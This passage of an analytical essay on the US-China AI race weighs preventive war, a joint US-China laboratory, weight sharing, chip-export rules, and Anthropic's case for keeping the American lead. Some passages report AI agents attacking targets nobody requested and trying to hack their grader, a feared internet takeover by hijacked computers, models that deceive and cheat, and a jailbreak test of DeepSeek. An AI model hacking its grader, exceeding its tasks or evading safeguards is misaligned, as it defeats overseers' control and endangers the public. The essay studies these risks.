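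The evidence on that claim is mixed. China has good spies and strong reasons to watch American AI closely. But Delaney says that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Chinese officials could therefore misjudge what American research will lead to, even if their spies report on it accurately. Beijing has publicly dismissed recent warnings, which suggests it doesn't feel cornered now, though a worried government might say the same thing.

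Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to come second. They could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then copy what works and expect to put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control a powerful system built by a private company.

If China expected to be dominated, an American promise of good behaviour would not help much. This is Powell's problem again, because the usual pressures on governments to keep their promises would no longer apply to a country that had won. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. This would constrain the technology as well as the politicians, but he expects Washington to resist such a strict limit on itself.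 China would also need a way to check that the AI actually had the rule.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence because the players knew the scenario was about transformative AI, while real officials may be much less sure what they are looking at.

### Would the laggard see it coming?

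A preventive attack also requires early enough warning. If superintelligence arrives very suddenly, China may not notice until it is too late to act. If it arrives slowly, China can probably keep up, so there is no decisive advantage to prevent. Delaney thinks progress over months or years is the dangerous case, because China could fall behind but still have time to respond.

Even then, no single event would make it clear to China that it had to act. AI takes over AI research gradually, and the United States could add computing power in small steps without giving China an obvious reason to strike. Delaney replies that a vague threshold can also deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone must do to be shot down, and Russia is probably more careful as a result.

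Secrecy makes the timing harder to judge. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma about American security. If China can steal the research and the model weights, it can keep pace and the United States gains little from racing. If it can't, China may turn to force. So tighter security at American laboratories, which looks purely defensive, could make an attack more likely. It could also make a mistaken attack more likely, because a rival that remembers how Anthropic held back Mythos might imagine a much bigger hidden lead. Powell's model leaves out such mistakes because it assumes that both sides know each other's strength.

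Many scholars doubt that a large gap will open. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time and commercial companies to publicise their breakthroughs. For a similar reason, Dan Wang doubts that any country will gain a decisive advantage. Sam Roggeveen, discussing Wang's letter for the Lowy Institute, notes that being first to the atomic bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but says it is less clear how much coming second mattered in the Cold War. His comparison suggests that a short lead is most dangerous if the two countries are already fighting, for example over Taiwan.

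The historical evidence is mixed. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare". But Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, reports that the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor was right, governments have often gone to war because they feared decline, with much less reason to fear it than a rival's superintelligence would give them.

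### Would sharing remove the motive?

Chadefaux gives some theoretical support to the parity that Goldstein and Salib want. He asks why a rising state doesn't reassure its rival by giving up some of its future strength. He shows that in a simple model with no hidden information, war never happens if the two states can bargain over the sources of power. A transfer of weapons or territory is more credible than a promise because it changes what each side could do later.

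But Chadefaux finds that domestic politics, third countries and the difficulty of trading one kind of power for another can all make such bargains not worth striking. In his basic model, he also assumes that military resources are useful only for fighting, whereas an AI model that helps design a weapon may also be the leader's most valuable product. One of his historical examples is France pulling its troops back 10 kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, but Germany declared war on France four days later.

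Sharing a model once is probably worse than it sounds, because it can delay the crisis while giving the laggard a better chance of winning if it fights. In the invented example, suppose the leader shares its best model and the laggard's chance of winning a war rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the leader then pulls ahead again and the laggard expects its chance to fall to 0.05, fighting is worth 0.4 to the laggard instead of 0.3, while waiting is still worth only 0.1. Mueller argues more generally that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but tends to increase its ability to attack.

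So sharing has to continue and to cover computing power as well as models. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory is an attempt to do both.

The timing of sharing also matters. Once a large gap has opened, closing it shifts power away from the leader, which then has a preventive motive of its own. If the leader would win with probability 0.95 today but only 0.5 after the laggard catches up, then under the same formula (with *c* = 0.1) fighting now is worth 0.85 to the leader and waiting is worth 0.46. A leader can refuse to share, but it can't always stop a rival from catching up by itself. The United States was in roughly this position before the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and it did not attack, so the motive is not enough by itself to cause a war. Still, it is safer to prevent a gap from opening than to close one suddenly.

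Katzke and Futerman would rather that neither country built superintelligence. They call the choice a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those values, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even quite imperfect inspections could be enough. But this result depends on the low value given to racing alone. A government that values it at 20 instead of 2 will race even if it is certain that its rival has stopped.

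Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Two runners at the starting line should agree to call it off, but a runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably keep running. A large lead therefore gives the leading state less reason to make a deal at the time when the state behind has the most reason to attack.

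## What would giving rivals more access achieve?

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US–China laboratory that would share both models and computing power on an ongoing basis. Most other proposals would share less. Some would narrow the American lead, while others would give China more access but leave the lead roughly unchanged.

### A laboratory run by both countries

Goldstein and Salib think neither the United States nor China would agree to disarm by giving up frontier AI, because they would also lose the medical research and economic growth that the same models would bring. The United States and Russia did partly disarm when they limited their nuclear launchers under the New START treaty, but a government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals.

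Goldstein and Salib think a promise to share models would fail on its own, since either side could hide its best one. Sharing still looks easier, because a country that gives away a copy of a model keeps its own.

Goldstein and Salib's solution is for the United States and China to build the best model together. A leading laboratory from each country would merge staff, knowledge and intellectual property. They imagine OpenAI and DeepSeek becoming "OpenSeek", with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two countries would have equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue from its profits. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so that it could hire the best researchers and quickly build up the world's largest stock of chips. It would train one base model and adapt it to each country's politics and values. The two countries would split inference compute roughly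 equally.

Inspectors would have less to check than under a treaty covering all AI. Each government would only need to be confident that the other was not building a model better than the joint one. Goldstein and Salib expect the very best models to require industrial facilities too large to hide easily. They also think the laboratory would be more careful, since neither country would have to worry that stopping for safety tests would let the other win.

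However, the joint laboratory would have to remain the best in the world. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave out Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and many others. If one of them overtook it, that company's home country would have the better model even though nobody had cheated. Each government would therefore have to hold back its own companies or bring them into the project, and trust the other to do the same.

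An outsider might also overtake the joint laboratory with a better training method instead of more chips. Goldstein and Salib argue that a method that gets good results from a few chips should get much better results from many, so the laboratory with the most chips should stay ahead. But their argument only works if the joint laboratory learns the method.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a frontier project for only the United States and its allies, because including an adversary would create an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft. That risk is a weaker objection to a joint laboratory whose purpose is to let Chinese researchers learn what American ones know. But a researcher who left after two years there would be an ideal recruit for a secret national project, so the laboratory could make cheating easier. Using one base model also means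 a hidden flaw could reach both governments at once.

Even if the two countries achieved parity, it might not last. Goldstein and Salib discuss races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. In their illustration, AI that is 5% better than a rival's might win its owner an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might win 20%. They conclude that when two competitors are level, neither has much to gain from a small investment in pulling ahead, especially if the other can match it. This seems too optimistic, because the first small gain may make the larger ones possible. A government that believes the race has momentum could have a strong reason to try to pull ahead secretly.

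### Identical models, unequal compute

The equal split of compute is probably the hardest part of the plan to carry out. Without it, the two countries could have identical weights but one could have seven times the compute, the American advantage that Goujon and Reynolds expect in 2027 if Chinese firms can rent US compute. If the country with less compute can run 100,000 copies of the model, the other can run 700,000. A software review that takes the first country a week would take the second a day, if the work divides neatly. The extra copies also allow more attempts at hard problems. If one attempt to break into a computer has a 10% chance of success, seven independent attempts have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

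Seven times as many copies usually won't mean seven times as much power. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't really independent, and factories or laboratory experiments may limit progress more than thinking does. Brundage and Werner (2025) make a similar point about training in *America First Meets Safety First*, that a tenfold increase in compute brings much less than a tenfold improvement. A ratio of 7 is also far less alarming than the 10,000 in Goldstein and Salib's example, and it might be compatible with peace if the weaker country could still defend itself. The advantage would be more worrying if the extra copies worked on AI research in secret, because the two countries' models would soon differ.

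To even out a seven-to-one split in compute, the leader would have to transfer three of its seven units, or 43%, leaving each side with four. Alternatively, it could stop expanding while its rival built six more. The countries would also have to keep rebalancing as they added new chips.

### Letting a rival run a model without copying it

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible compromise between online access and handing over the weights. A tamper-resistant processor next to each AI chip would check what the chip does and, if necessary, block it. The leader could then send its model to secured chips in the rival country. The rival could use it privately and permanently, but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards.

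This would give the rival more dependable access than a subscription, but the rival wouldn't learn from it how to build the next model. The arrangement also depends on hardware that both governments trust, and each might suspect the other of planting a backdoor. One of Aarne and Petrie's suggestions is to use two security processors, one from each bloc, and to lock the device if their outputs don't match.

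Protecting the weights would be harder than stopping large-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a country tried to slip in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would include at least one about 63% of the time. But stealing a model might take only one compromised device, which would have a 0.1% chance of being sampled. Cameras in factories, tamper-evident packaging and inspections of data centres would help, but a single failure could leak the model permanently.

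The hardware would not solve the problem of hidden models either. In principle, chips could be built to block a new model from running until its developer had shared it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model in the meantime. They think governments would more likely enforce sharing by other means, and the leader could even charge a market price.

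They also consider a mutual veto, in which each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI compute. They don't expect anyone to use it regularly, but it would give lagging countries some leverage when asking the leader to slow down or share its technology. The danger is that a country might secretly disable the switch on its own chips and then turn off everyone else's.

### Can open weights do the same without a treaty?

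Publishing a model's weights gives every country access on the same day, without negotiations or inspectors, and no government can withdraw that access later. Such access became more attractive in June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 days later, and its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, expects other countries to be reluctant to give up Chinese models now, because American ones could become unavailable overnight.

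But open weights currently do little to give China access to the most capable American models, because the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed, while Chinese companies publish many of their best. American companies are among those that benefit most from the Chinese models. MacCarthy cites an industry analyst's report that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. In July 2026, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* warned Britain against copying any American ban on such models, because a ban would hurt smaller companies that can't afford the leading American laboratories' fees.

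China benefits indirectly from its companies' openness. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted in Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, calls it a "brilliant move" because knowledge spreads faster between Chinese companies. A company that can study a competitor's model doesn't have to repeat all of the competitor's work.

Sharing the most advanced American AI in this way would require American companies to open their models too. In *China has all but caught up*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the large AI companies, suggests forcing all developers to give their weights, designs and training data to accredited scientists and research organisations. He would combine this with an agreement with China to dedicate AI to the public good. His example is CERN, the European physics laboratory where thousands of scientists from many countries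 work on shared projects and publish the results.

Marcus's plan would stop the leader from publishing an old model while keeping a better one private, but only if inspectors could find the better one. It also leaves open who would pay for training, since a company can't charge as much for a model when others have copies. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says that as models become more expensive to train, Chinese companies will be more tempted to close them and charge for access. More capable models are also more dangerous to publish.

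Open release also would not change the difference in compute. Marcus notes that running Kimi K3 requires large-scale hardware, and Brookings says limited access to compute constrains Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that compute is now the deciding factor because American and Chinese models are nearly equal. If so, publishing every American model would help China less than people on either side of the argument tend to assume. It would be much more useful to criminals and small states that could never have built a frontier model.

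### Beijing's case against monopoly

The Chinese government also argues for sharing AI, but mainly on grounds of fairness and development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said a few countries and companies held most of the key resources and capabilities. The Star's *China warns of AI 'monopoly' as US effort quickens* (2025) quotes his warning that monopoly and restrictions would make AI an "exclusive game". Li also acknowledged that a semiconductor shortage was a major bottleneck for China, so China itself faced the problem he was complaining about.

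Beijing set out its position in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on the day of Li's speech. It describes AI as an international public good and asks governments to:

- reduce and remove barriers to technology
- build open-source communities across borders
- help developing countries get computing infrastructure, training and data.

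It also encourages leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories that would help developing countries build their own abilities. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would instead bring together the two strongest powers.

President Xi Jinping developed the argument a year later in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned against a "new historical injustice". He also opposed stretching national security to put one country's security above that of others, which Chatham House reads as a criticism of the United States. Alongside openness, he called for keeping AI under human control and for monitoring, early warnings and emergency systems.

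Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also offered 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system and announced centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union. A government action plan released the same day also covered access to computing power, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). These measures could be very useful to a country with few AI engineers but would hardly change the balance between China and the United States.

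The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is the institutional part of this effort, but its declared aims and main functions don't oblige members to hand over their best models. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and by November it had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Its declared aims include wider access to AI technologies and services. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development.

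Some members want more. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If that demand were met in full, China would bear much of the cost because it has the most to give. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. As of October, no member of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies had signed up, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

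Schaefer thinks China is using its popular open models and WAICO to make developing countries dependent on Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, writing in the same DigiChina forum, doubts that Beijing would put diversity above its own political preferences. Taiwan, for example, is building a language model on local data to avoid relying on Chinese ones, and she can't imagine Beijing supporting it. These are good reasons to doubt Beijing's motives, but a clinic that downloads a free model benefits whatever the motive, and the complaint about concentration would be just as valid if a poorer country made it.

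A better test is what China does when its own models become valuable enough to protect. The action plan calls for only "non-sensitive" technology resources to flow freely, and a government can classify its best models as sensitive. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, notes reports from July suggesting that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models.

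The United States could make a conditional offer of its own. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), member countries would regulate frontier AI and share its benefits widely, but restrict non-members' access to essential inputs. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to share civilian nuclear technology. This could give many countries better medicine and higher incomes without giving them equal AI. If China were not a member, Beijing would presumably see the scheme as another exclusive arrangement.

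### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang wants to sell chips to China to keep Chinese companies dependent on American compute, though his argument is sometimes mistaken for one in favor of parity. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips have to rework it if they switch to Huawei's. Nvidia can also spend the revenue on designing better chips. Jamison argues more broadly that a country protects its technological advantage by spreading its products until the rest of the world is "hooked".

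Trump administration officials have made similar arguments. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) describes President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which was powerful but no longer its best. The administration said this would increase American companies' market share while preserving the US hardware lead. Earlier in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended selling China the H20 by saying it was only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

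But an old American chip that trails Nvidia's best can still be better than what Chinese companies can buy at home. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, which AI Frontiers treats as China's best chip, and 50% more memory bandwidth, so it can move data in and out of memory faster. Quantity matters too, because enough H200s can train and run a competitive model. The rules issued in January 2026 would have let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers bought, or as many as 2 million.

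AI Frontiers proposes pegging exports to China's own chips instead. American companies could sell chips about as good as the best that Chinese manufacturers produce in commercially relevant quantities, so a single prototype wouldn't unlock better imports. The proposal would also cap the number of chips so that total American compute stayed about eight or nine times China's, slightly below its estimate of the current ratio. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants a stricter rule that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one.

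A simplified example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and the United States then doubles its total to 200.

| Rule | Most China could have | Resulting US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| China may import half as much compute as the US adds | 60 | 3.3 to 1 |
| US keeps an advantage of 8 to 1 | 25 | 8 to 1 |
| Moolenaar's minimum of 10 to 1 | 20 | 10 to 1 |

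The first row extends the H200 rule to all American chips and excludes chips made in China. The other two rows count all of China's compute, including domestic chips. China's compute at least doubles in all three cases, so a rule that preserves the American advantage can still greatly increase what China can do.

A cap depends on an accurate estimate of how much compute China already has, and the estimates differ widely. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. AI Frontiers warns that updating the estimate once a year could lead officials to approve or block a whole year's orders by mistake, and any chips wrongly approved would remain in use long after officials corrected the error.

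Pegging also weakens the commercial argument for selling. If American chips are no better than Huawei's, Chinese companies have less reason to depend on them, although they may still prefer Nvidia's software or need more chips than Huawei can supply. And because the cap counts China's own chips, it would allow American companies to sell fewer as their Chinese competitors produced more.

A fixed ratio offers some protection to a Chinese government worried about future domination, because it could keep China from falling too far behind for a few years. But Washington would have the strongest reason to stop shipments during a crisis. China's best protection against that is to make its own chips, which Huang hoped selling to China would discourage.

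## Why do others want the leader to keep its lead?

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, want Chinese companies to have less access to American chips and models. They share the fear that a rushed competition could end with humans losing control of AI. But they think a country can take the time to be careful only when it is well ahead, and they don't trust the Chinese Communist Party with the most capable systems.

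### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the competition with China could go. In one, the United States has made it much harder for Chinese companies to smuggle chips, rent them abroad or distil American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. If an American laboratory then makes a leap as large as Mythos, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to write the rules for AI and repair weaknesses in their own computer systems. Other countries want to buy from the United States and ally with it, which strengthens its lead and gives it more leverage over China.

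In the other scenario, Washington leaves these loopholes open or sells China more chips. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China's companies and army adopt them faster than Americans adopt theirs. Chinese hackers get into more of the infrastructure that other countries depend on. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries, running second-tier but cheap models.

Even in the scenario Anthropic fears, China doesn't have the best models, which means Anthropic considers even a narrow American lead dangerous. In May it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, which is closer to that scenario than to the one it wants. So it is arguing for a much larger lead than the United States has now.

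The paper gives no probabilities for either scenario. It also says that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression, without considering that the same advantage might provoke a preventive attack.

### Slowing down without being overtaken

In his September essay, Amodei says he wants to use the lead to slow down AI development. AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in convinced him that development must slow down. In the break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

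He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

However, Amodei would not let democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects would otherwise "pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". If China keeps going at full speed, delaying an American model by a year uses up a year of the lead, so the extra one or two years that Amodei wants would use up the whole 12 to 24 months that his company hopes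 to secure. A lead of several months would allow a delay of only that length.

This calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese laboratories keep up partly by distilling American models, they will have less to copy when American developers slow down, and the American lead will last longer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks that lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if it is judged by whether China would go on to push the frontier much further itself. If he is right, the United States could slow down considerably without first widening its lead.

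A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. The investor Marc Andreessen agrees that China must not win, but he opposes safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his essay against such regulation, in which he calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI."

Even with a lead over China, American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI will still feel pressure to hurry if their closest competitors are each other. Amodei's plan therefore has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He acknowledges that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.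 In his November essay, he outlines legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### A model of teams cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

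Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of a safe victory. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. The rival will therefore cut corners to overtake if *es* is greater than Δ. The safest level at which the leader can still be sure of winning is

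*s* = Δ / *e*

or 1 if that is lower. For example, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.6, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. With no lead, competition drives safety to zero.

Teams that know only their own capability choose *s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, all choose μ / (*ne*), with the same maximum. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ = 2, which means capability can differ by up to twice the advantage from abandoning safety altogether.

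| Number of teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Having more teams makes disaster more likely because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. Going from two teams to five halves the average gap between the top two. Enmity between teams also makes them more willing to risk a disaster to stop someone else from winning.

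Information about capability can increase the risk. Teams that know they are weak cut safety to make up for it, which forces stronger teams to cut theirs as well. Knowing nothing about capability is never more dangerous than knowing something, but knowing every team's capability isn't always more dangerous than knowing only one's own. For example, with two teams, a μ of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both teams'. The result suggests that inspections may be less dangerous if they check a rival's safety measures than if they reveal how close it is to winning.

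The model supports Anthropic's claim that a close race makes caution harder. But reducing enmity helps as much as increasing the lead, and measures that increase the lead may also increase enmity. For example, if new restrictions increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the rival resents them so much that enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

The model's worst case is two separate teams with the same capability, but Goldstein and Salib want to make the two sides equal by merging the American and Chinese teams. A single team with no competitors has no reason to cut safety, so the model supports their joint laboratory as long as nobody outside it can compete.

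The model leaves out a lot. Teams receive their capability by chance and choose a safety level once, so they can't spend years widening a lead or learn from an accident. They judge the risks correctly, whereas an overconfident leader might be reckless however far ahead it was. No team steals another's AI, shares safety research or starts a war. The model accounts for what the winner does with a safe AI only through the losers' dislike of losing.

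### Authoritarian use of AI

Anthropic also worries about how the winner would use AI, which is a separate reason to keep the lead. Even an AI that obeyed its developers perfectly could be dangerous in the hands of a dictatorship. Anthropic fears that AI could replace the people who now carry out surveillance and repression. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Frontier models could make such a system cheaper and far more thorough, and China already exports surveillance technology to other autocracies.

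Some also want the leader to keep its lead for military reasons. The Chinese army buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that help coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic thinks a government could put a new cyberattack or targeting capability to military use within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, Beijing would have had the first chance to search for flaws in American infrastructure.

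Amodei made a related case against parity in an early 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he expects that even with equal AI, China could devote more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it also has a larger industrial base. On this view, equal models would not keep the two countries balanced, and the United States needs better models to make up for having fewer factories.

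The argument that parity would be unstable is probably the strongest direct objection to giving China equal AI, because it applies even if parity is achievable. The argument about repression is weaker. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang without today's frontier models, and a government two years behind would still have very powerful tools. An American lead would do more to protect people outside China than people inside it.

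Anthropic's argument also depends on the leading country remaining a democracy that respects other countries' rights. Shultz objects that the United States is the country currently relying on AI for military dominance, and mentions its war with Iran. Elections and courts let Americans restrain their government in ways Chinese citizens can't, but they do little for foreigners, who can't vote in American elections. A large lead could also help an American leader who wanted to escape those restraints.

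### How would better models win wars?

Amodei warned in his September essay that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that democracies need strong AI for their defence, but he calls Amodei's argument an "incomplete link chain", because a country with a better model still has to get the minerals, build the factories, train the soldiers and move the equipment to the battlefield. He wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to name a specific gap, such as cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

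The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticizes policymakers for fearing that China would gain "unspecified advantages" from being first to artificial general intelligence. Anthropic's paper is more specific about cyberattacks, where its case is most convincing. Mythos found large numbers of software flaws, and exploiting them doesn't require new factories. The drone example involves many more steps, and China's industrial strength would matter at most of them.

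Anthropic also admits in its paper that better models are not enough, because China could overcome a deficit in model intelligence by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply around the world. But if adoption can outweigh a gap between models, a lead in models is less decisive than it would have to be to justify almost any sacrifice to keep it.

Bauschard also finds an inconsistency in Amodei's essay: Amodei fears that advanced AI will escape human control, yet in his warnings about China he assumes that it will obey whichever government owns it. Both dangers could be real at different levels of capability, or in different systems. But the more likely AI is to escape everyone's control, the less it matters which country builds it first.

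### The more holders, the greater the risk

Another argument for a lead is that each additional organisation with a dangerous model adds to the risk that thieves steal it, employees misuse it or the organisation deploys it carelessly. This would apply even if China were a friendly democracy. A single leak or release could be enough to cause harm, because nobody can then recall the model or keep its safeguards in place.

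Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. By its account, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than leading American models did.

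These findings are relevant, but DeepSeek's model dates from 2025, and a model that agrees to help build a weapon may not be able to. American safeguards have failed too, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5. Shultz also objects to Amodei's claim that US companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks while Chinese companies will take them. OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models.

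The danger depends on what the leader shares. Publishing a model's weights gives it to everyone, including criminals. Selling chips to China could help dozens of developers, some of which might publish what they build. Sending a model to one well-guarded Chinese laboratory adds only one holder, though the US government can't supervise it. The proliferation argument is therefore strongest against open release and weakest against a single joint laboratory. It would also be somewhat weaker if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, as Anthropic says they are beginning to do.

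A lead can give defenders time to prepare before dangerous capabilities spread. With access to Mythos, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Many more companies will have time to make such repairs if hostile hackers get a similar model two years later instead of two months later. However, the delay helps only those whom the leader allows to use the model. Most governments didn't have access to Mythos in April, and an American lead over China wouldn't have given them access.

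The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects more broadly that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, rules agreed among democracies can't contain it, because other countries will face the same risks and create some of their own. The institute wants the United Nations to start working on verification before the next major advance, and to give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. An American lead might allow time to negotiate these measures, but it wouldn't replace the negotiations.

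### Can the leader raise everyone's standards?

Anthropic has long justified building frontier models by saying that it can set a good example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In the November essay, he explains how this can work through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

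Amodei thinks setting an example works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that a company can set the same example from second place, and Amodei accepts in a footnote to his essay that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz also objects that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

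Anthropic promised in September to give embedded evaluators full employee-like access, and its example seems to have influenced OpenAI, which followed. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

This kind of influence is likely to be much weaker in China. Anthropic influences other companies through researchers and customers who can choose between them, and it doesn't sell its models in China. A Chinese laboratory might still copy a published safety technique, but it could do that whether or not the inventor was in the lead. The race to the top is therefore a better argument for a careful American company leading its American competitors than for America leading China.

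### Would China accept second place?

Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it says are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Amodei similarly argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would start with narrow agreements, such as testing powerful models before release and banning AI help with biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could follow.

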